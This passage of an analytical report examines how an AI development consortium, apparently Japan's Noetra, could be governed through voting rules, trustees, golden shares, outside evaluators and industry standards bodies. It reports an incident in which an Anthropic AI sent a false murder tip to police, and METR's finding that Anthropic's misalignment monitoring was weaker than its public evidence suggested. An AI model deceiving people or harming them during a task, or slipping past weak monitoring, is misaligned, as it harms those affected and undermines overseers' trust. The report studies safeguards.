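Timing is another weakness. The founders would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Comsat lost control of Intelsat partly because other countries' traffic grew faster than America's. A country that led an AGI project for five years might instead become stronger, and would then have little reason to give up votes.

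The plan would also limit national consortia, because members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ operations. Noetra's planned centre could perform that many in about ten weeks, using 8-bit numbers at 35 percent utilisation. Its 44 owners would then need permission from a body in which Japan shared 15 percent of the equity with seven other countries.

### When one investor owns competitors

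Power can also concentrate without a merger. When an investor owns shares in two competing companies, which economists call common ownership, the investor gains little if one takes customers from the other. Suppose an airline could earn an extra $10 million by cutting fares, but its competitor would lose $15 million. Someone who owned only the first airline would want the cut, but an investor with 5 percent of both would lose $250,000.

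In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) tested whether common ownership reduces competition among American airlines, where each route is a separate market with public data on fares. They measured concentration with a modified Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The ordinary index adds up the squares of the companies' market shares, so two airlines with half a route each score 50² + 50² = 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The modified index adds points when airlines share owners. If each of the two airlines gave its competitor's profits 40 percent as much weight as its own, the modified index would add 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.4 = 2,000 points.

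In 2014, common ownership of competing airlines increased market concentration on the average route by about ten times the amount at which American officials then presumed that a merger would harm competition, according to *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025). Azar and colleagues estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been if the airlines had had separate owners.

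Fares might also affect who buys airline shares, so the economists looked for a change in ownership that had little to do with airlines. In 2009 the asset manager BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. Estimates from this change suggest that common ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 percent overall. The purchase itself accounted for a rise of only about half a percent.

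Competition among the airlines could weaken without any instruction from the investors. Managers may prefer not to compete hard, and a large shareholder with stakes in every airline has little reason to push them to.

Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that the result came from market shares. The index still predicted fares when they combined real market shares with made-up ownership, but not when they combined real ownership with made-up market shares. They also pointed out that at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied. The link between the index and fares weakened considerably when they assumed that shareholders had lost control of bankrupt airlines, as seems likely.

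The original economists replied in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (2022) that the critics had not really held market shares fixed. If one of two equal airlines left a route, the critics' method still gave the other only half of the market, so the index fell even though ownership had not changed. Once they corrected this, increases in common ownership again went with higher fares, and the effect was larger than in the original study.

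Research on other industries has not settled the dispute. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Common Ownership Study Overview* (2025) reports no statistically significant link between common ownership and higher prices in any of 52 industries, and says this strongly refutes the theory. That claim is too strong, because a study can miss a real effect. Corporations provide some of the committee's funding, and its members include finance executives. On the other side, Tecu helped write both the airline study and the 2025 review.

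Ederer and Pellegrino (2025), in *A Tale of Two Networks*, estimated that common ownership reduced the total benefit to American consumers and producers by between 3.5 and 13.2 percent in 2021. But they assumed that companies take their shareholders' other investments into account, which is the point in dispute. Hemphill and Kahan's *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership* found that most of the proposed ways investors could soften competition were implausible or lacked good evidence.

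The effect of shared ownership may depend on who the owners are. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that airline fares were lower where the three largest index-fund managers had more common ownership, and higher where other shareholders did. Fares were also lower when airlines shared owners with companies in other industries, possibly because an investor who also owns hotels gains from cheap flights.

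Most of Noetra's owners resemble the hotel investor, because they will use the model and want it to be cheap. Owning Noetra together should barely affect competition between robot makers either. Suppose Fanuc owns 1 percent of Noetra and loses a sale to Yaskawa that would have earned it 1 million yen. If Yaskawa pays Noetra a 100,000 yen fee for that robot, Fanuc's share of the fee is at most 1,000 yen, which is far too little to make Fanuc compete less hard.

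Shared owners may also encourage research, since they gain when one company's discovery helps another. Aslan argues in *Why Common Ownership Can Increase Competition* that regulators should weigh such gains against higher prices. For a consortium set up to do research, the gains could well outweigh the effect on prices.

### SoftBank's stakes in Noetra and OpenAI

SoftBank Corp., a telecoms company, is the only core member of Noetra whose group has a large stake in a competing developer. Its parent, SoftBank Group, owns about 40 percent of it and agreed in February 2026 to raise its total investment in OpenAI to about $64.6 billion, for a stake of around 13 percent. SoftBank companies and OpenAI also each own half of a joint venture that sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses.

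Whether this matters depends on how much the two developers compete. Noetra's first model is meant to handle Japanese text and run AI agents, which is close to what OpenAI already sells. A later model that controls factory machines might overlap less with OpenAI's products.

Suppose Noetra and OpenAI compete for a contract worth 1 billion yen in profit, and SoftBank Corp. owns 15 percent of Noetra. If Noetra wins, SoftBank Corp.'s share of the profit is 150 million yen, of which its parent's share is 60 million. If OpenAI wins, the parent's share is 130 million yen. The parent would therefore prefer OpenAI to win, while SoftBank Corp.'s other shareholders would usually prefer Noetra.

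Supplying the computers could reverse the parent's preference. If SoftBank Corp. also earned 200 million yen from the contract by supplying Noetra's computers, the parent's share would be 80 million. A win for Noetra would then be worth 140 million yen to the parent, slightly more than a win for OpenAI. SoftBank Corp.'s promise to supply infrastructure gives the group a reason to want Noetra to succeed, though it also gives the group more influence over the company.

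SoftBank could not outvote the other three core members if they wanted to release a model. It could more easily slow the work as a supplier of computing power, and the other owners might not be able to tell whether a delay was deliberate. There is no public evidence that SoftBank has done this.

In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for about $5.4 billion. That business competes with Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki, which all own shares in Noetra. The three companies may hesitate to give Noetra their best data if engineers on loan from SoftBank can see it.

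The airline research can't show how SoftBank will behave, because it mostly concerns funds that invest in hundreds of companies and take little part in running them. SoftBank, by contrast, helped found Noetra and supplies it with staff. American officials also distinguish passive investors from active ones. According to Ederer and Tecu, the Justice Department and the FTC said in May 2025 that legal protections for passive investors do not cover using shares in competitors to encourage an industry to cut output.

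### When each side is right

Shared ownership spreads power when the members could not have built a comparable model alone and strong developers remain outside. The core members also need interests different enough that they do not always vote together, and some of the other owners need the skill and access to inspect the model. Noetra probably meets the first two conditions today. Outsiders cannot judge the other two because its voting agreements and inspection rights are not public.

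Shared ownership concentrates power when members close their own competitive projects, or when the members that control access would lose more to a new competitor than they would earn by supplying it. The danger grows if AI replaces the engineers who could have objected. Noetra could concentrate power even with the same shareholders, if its later models had no equal in Japan and its members had stopped building their own.

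## Rules that limit what dominant members can decide alone

Four core members that vote together can usually decide when to release a shared model and how strict its safety tests are. The founders can limit that power by changing the voting rules. They can also give some decisions to parties that own no part of the company, such as trustees, a government, outside evaluators or an industry body.

### Voting rules that favour stopping over loosening

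Under unequal voting, a small group of members can halt a release, but only a large majority can loosen a safety threshold. In the invented consortium, where four core members hold 15 percent each and forty minority members hold 1 percent each, the rules might look like this:

| Decision | Votes needed | Who has enough |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a release for 60 days | 10 percent | One core member, or ten minority members |
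| Loosen the threshold | 80 percent | Four core members and 20 minority members, or three and 35 |

During the halt, an outside tester tests the model for the danger the members named. If the model is below the threshold, the board can release it by ordinary majority. Releasing a model above the threshold counts as loosening the threshold and needs an 80 percent vote.

In the earlier example, a carmaker worried about its brand lost a board vote three to one. Under these rules, it could halt the release alone. Ten minority members could also halt it, even with no seat on the board.

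The founders would have to write these rules into the articles of association and require an 80 percent vote to change them. Otherwise the core members and seven minority members could delete them with an ordinary two-thirds vote.

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and the ban has lasted because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority, which the whaling countries have never won. But Norway used its right to object and kept whaling, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. A consortium member that holds a copy of the model's weights could escape a safety threshold in the same way.

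Minority votes may also be cheap to buy. In the earlier example of a harmful release, the core members together gained 68 billion yen and each minority member lost 100 million. To reach 80 percent, the core members would have to compensate 20 minority members, which would cost just over 2 billion yen. The consortium could ban such payments, but a supply contract or early access to the next model would work as well as cash and be harder to detect.

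A member that sells a competing product could misuse a halt to delay the model's release. Suppose the model is safe and would earn each core member 20 billion yen over five years, or about 330 million a month. One of them also sells older robots that bring in 1 billion yen a month until the model comes out. A 60-day halt would earn that member 2 billion yen from the robots and cost it about 670 million in lost income from the model, a net gain of about 1.3 billion. The other 43 members would together lose about 2.1 billion.

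If the member had to repay that 2.1 billion yen after a mistaken halt, it would end up 800 million yen worse off and would probably not try. But the same penalty would also deter the minority members from halting a release. If ten of them halted a safe model in good faith, each would owe about 280 million yen, almost three times what it stood to lose from the harmful release. A better rule would charge members only if the tester found that they had no evidence of danger.

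The consortium should also allow only one halt per version unless somebody produces new evidence. Without this limit, a competitor could halt an annual model six times in a row and keep it off the market for nearly the whole year. Even one halt made in good faith takes up a sixth of the time before the next version, which is the design's main drawback.

### Trustees who own no shares

Core members can't legally buy a trustee's vote with a supply contract. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best-known attempt to give trustees power over an AI developer. Its trustees elect a majority of the company's board and may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 report, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

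The trustees choose Anthropic's directors but do not normally decide on releases, so a model can reach customers before the trustees have reason to act. Anthropic needs their approval only in special cases. They also depend on the company for much of their information.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly all matters other than the trust's directors. The company keeps that power until it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

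Staff can also overrule decision-makers who hold no shares, as OpenAI's employees did when they forced its directors to reinstate Altman. Noetra's trustees would face a different threat, because a core member could withdraw its engineers.

A consortium could give its committee the power to halt a model's release, which is more direct than any power Anthropic's trustees have. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its safety committee could do this. The committee's chair sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent but not on the board of the company that sells the models. A consortium could go further and require the committee's consent before shareholders loosen a threshold, so that buying 20 minority votes would no longer be enough to loosen it.

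Whoever appoints the committee can still undermine it. If shareholders elect it by simple majority, the core members choose everyone on it. Instead, the core members could appoint one person, the minority members another, and outside bodies the remaining three. Japan's AI Safety Institute could nominate someone to Noetra's committee, though the institute's head helped select Noetra for funding. Committee members should serve fixed terms, and the board should not be able to dismiss them over a decision it dislikes.

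Such a committee would cost little to run. If its members and staff cost 300 million yen a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of the project's first-year budget. The greater drawback is excessive caution. Committee members gain nothing from a release, but the public will blame them for an accident, so they may block a model whose benefits clearly outweigh its risks.

### A government share or a condition on public money

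A special share, often called a golden share, lets a government veto certain decisions even if it owns almost none of the company. Britain kept such shares in many of the companies it privatised in the 1980s, including Rolls-Royce. Japan's minister of economy, trade and industry holds one in Inpex, the country's largest oil and gas producer, and can use it to block a merger or the sale of important assets. In 2025 the Japanese government planned to take one in Rapidus, a chipmaker whose founding investors include Sony, SoftBank and NEC.

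These shares mostly protect national supplies and technology. A consortium could create one that covers safety, giving its holder a veto over loosening a threshold or releasing a model that has crossed it. South Korea could negotiate such a share if it goes ahead with its plan to make equity investments in its national AI programme. Noetra would have to issue a new class of share for the state.

A government may use its veto for purposes other than the one it was granted for. The United States took a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. Three months later, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. It reversed the decision after the commerce secretary warned that the government would use its share, according to The Wall Street Journal. The government saved jobs without casting a formal vote, and a minister could put the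 same pressure on an AI consortium to give a favoured company access to its models.

The EU's Court of Justice has set useful limits on such powers. In 2002, it rejected France's special share in the oil company Elf but accepted Belgium's in two gas companies. The Belgian minister had to object within a strict deadline and give reasons, and the companies could challenge the decision in court. The French minister's power was much vaguer. An AI consortium could copy the Belgian terms and add a list of the dangers that justify a veto.

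In Noetra's case, a veto might also go unused, because METI's minister would have to choose between a safety warning and the ministry's own target of yearly releases.

A condition on public funding would be simpler because it needs only a contract clause. NEDO could refuse to pass Noetra at the annual stage gate until an outside tester had checked the model for specified dangers. NEDO could add this clause when the first contract ends in March 2028, or earlier if it revises the project's targets.

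The penalty for breaking the condition would have to be large. Suppose the invented consortium had a contract worth 383.4 billion yen, NEDO's limit for Noetra's first contract year. If the state withheld 5 percent, the company would lose about 19 billion yen, but each core member's 15 percent share of that loss would be only 2.9 billion, far less than the 17 billion each gained from the harmful release described earlier. The state would have to withhold more than 113 billion yen, almost a third of the contract, to make the release unprofitable for the core members.

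Withholding that much funding could halt the whole project and leave engineers and chips idle, so the consortium might not believe the threat. The condition would also lapse when the funding ends. A special share would last longer, but investors might pay less for a company whose decisions a minister can veto.

### Outside evaluators with standing access

A committee or a minister can act only on a danger that somebody reports. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators usually see a model only briefly before release. With standing access, they could also follow its training and examine internal records, and the developer would find it harder to show them only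 its best evidence.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, shows how an outsider can add to a developer's own assessment. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reason matters because the next model may be more capable.

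METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But METR could not make Anthropic change anything. Its review also came out almost three months after the period it covered, which would be almost a quarter of the time between Noetra's planned annual releases. A consortium would therefore need a rule for what happens after a bad review. It could, for instance, give the evaluator the same right to a 60-day halt as a group of members with 10 percent of the votes.

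"Employee-level access" is also harder to define in a consortium. Noetra's staff will include engineers on loan from competing companies. Some of the most dangerous versions of its model may be on a member's computers, and the evaluator would need to test those too. The evaluator might also see training data that one shareholder is not allowed to show another, so its contract would have to protect trade secrets but still let it publish its conclusions without the board's approval.

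Evaluators who need repeat business may go easy on the companies that hire them. A consortium could reduce this pressure by hiring an evaluator for three years, paying in advance and requiring the safety committee's consent to dismiss it.

The one-page White House accord that six companies signed in September calls for internal controls, an internal team to run them and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It also calls for an independent board-level committee to review progress. The accord cannot be enforced, and President Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

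The companies set dates for these steps on 3 December. Each agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Each is also to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027 and aims to hold its first board review by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

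Nvidia signed the accord, so its new auditor might examine the Nemotron Coalition's first model before release. The coalition's other members could then benefit from a check they had not negotiated. But Nvidia could release the model before the auditor finished, because the accord does not require it to wait.

The American government has been stricter about accidents than about audits. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police, the government's AI task force told companies that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional", according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

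Some governments plan to make outside checks compulsory. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. Australia's government announced in November that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation and would create a regulator to enforce this. The government has not yet decided which companies the law will cover or when it will start, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A consortium that sells abroad may eventually need an evaluator even if its core members do not want one.

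### Thresholds set by an industry body

An industry body could set the safety threshold instead of the consortium's members. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published a plan for an American body that would test the most capable models before release. He took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by the fees and fines they pay.

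Developers would fund the body Hassabis proposed, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever its developer came from and whether or not its weights were open. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year.

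The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier and test them for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests that affect national security, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Startups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

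The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed Hassabis's plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Amodei supported the aim but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates American aviation. Hassabis's plan would also create that power if Congress or an agency later made its tests compulsory, though private experts would still write them.

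Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began discussing a standards body after Hassabis published his essay, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly considering a similar regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which also oversees FINRA.

The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information. Officials then told the other three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

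The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by 24 September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set rules for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would also test models itself.

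The new plan keeps FINRA's form but not the legal powers that make FINRA effective:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | Federal oversight | None |
| Who must take part | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Nobody at first, later every frontier developer selling in the United States | Undecided |
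| What happens after a breach | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not announced |

A developer could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its model unless customers, insurers or governments required membership, whereas a broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business.

Zuckerberg rejects shared safety standards and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products. He reportedly also advised Trump against them by phone. Yet Meta signed the White House accord five days after The Information's report. The two positions are consistent because Meta hires its own auditor and sets its own standards under the accord, while the Standards Authority would let Meta's competitors help write them.

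Meta and many developers of open models will probably stay out of the first round of evaluations. The Standards Authority could include them later if their models pass a capability test, which the Authority would write. Some people in the industry fear the test will become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish their weights. A consortium would share this concern, because no one from Noetra or the Korean teams is known to have joined the planning.

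Even the choice of advisers could create a conflict of interest. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, METR's founder, though the companies may not have approached everyone on their list. If she advised the body on certifying auditors, she would have to stay out of any decision about METR or its competitors.

The Standards Authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still appears to be only a plan. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, The Straits Times reported, but none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December. On 28 September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described the authority's enforcement powers as undecided and said the companies were still considering candidates for chief executive.

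Other projects are easy to mistake for a launch. The December deadlines come from the White House accord and apply to each company separately. OpenAI also supports the Appia Foundation, which is writing detailed criteria for checking whether AI systems meet international standards, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Hassabis was still calling for international standards on 4 December, at the launch of AI principles backed by King Charles, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

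If the body does start work, a consortium could adopt its thresholds without joining. The members would agree that the company must follow the published threshold or their own, whichever is stricter. Neither the core members nor the three American companies that wrote the published threshold could then loosen the company's limit alone. The 30-day review would take about a twelfth of the time between annual releases.

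Noetra would benefit less from this than a frontier developer would. Its first model may fall below any benchmark for frontier models, and Hassabis's list of dangers does not include a robot arm hitting a worker. Noetra would still have to write its own safety thresholds for machines, perhaps using the work of Japan's AI Safety Institute.

### Exit, votes and safety findings

Members also need a few rules that make these safeguards harder to avoid.

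**Exit.** A member that leaves should delete its copies of the weights, let the evaluator inspect its systems, and continue to apply the consortium's safety threshold to any model it built from those weights. An inspection can't rule out a hidden copy, so the contract should also set a large penalty for keeping one.

Members that vote against loosening a safety threshold should be able to sell their shares back to the company at a fair price. If the invented company had 150 billion yen in assets and all 20 minority members that lost the vote left, it would owe them 30 billion yen, which gives the core members a reason to compromise. But the company would then have a fifth less to pay victims if the model caused an accident, so the core members should have to replace the money before the release.

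**Publication of votes.** Within 30 days of a vote on a release or a threshold change, the company should publish how each director and shareholder voted and why. Customers could then see whether 44 companies wanted a release or only four. The company should keep private any technical details that would help an attacker, as well as members' plans for their own products, which competitors could use to coordinate.

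**Equal access to safety findings.** Minority members can't use their right to halt a release if they learn of a danger only after the model is out. Every member should receive the same summary of the test results at the same time, at least two weeks before the board votes. Engineers on loan should have to keep the results confidential until the summary goes out. If a core member changes its own plans before then, the safety committee should be able to ask what that member knew and who told it.
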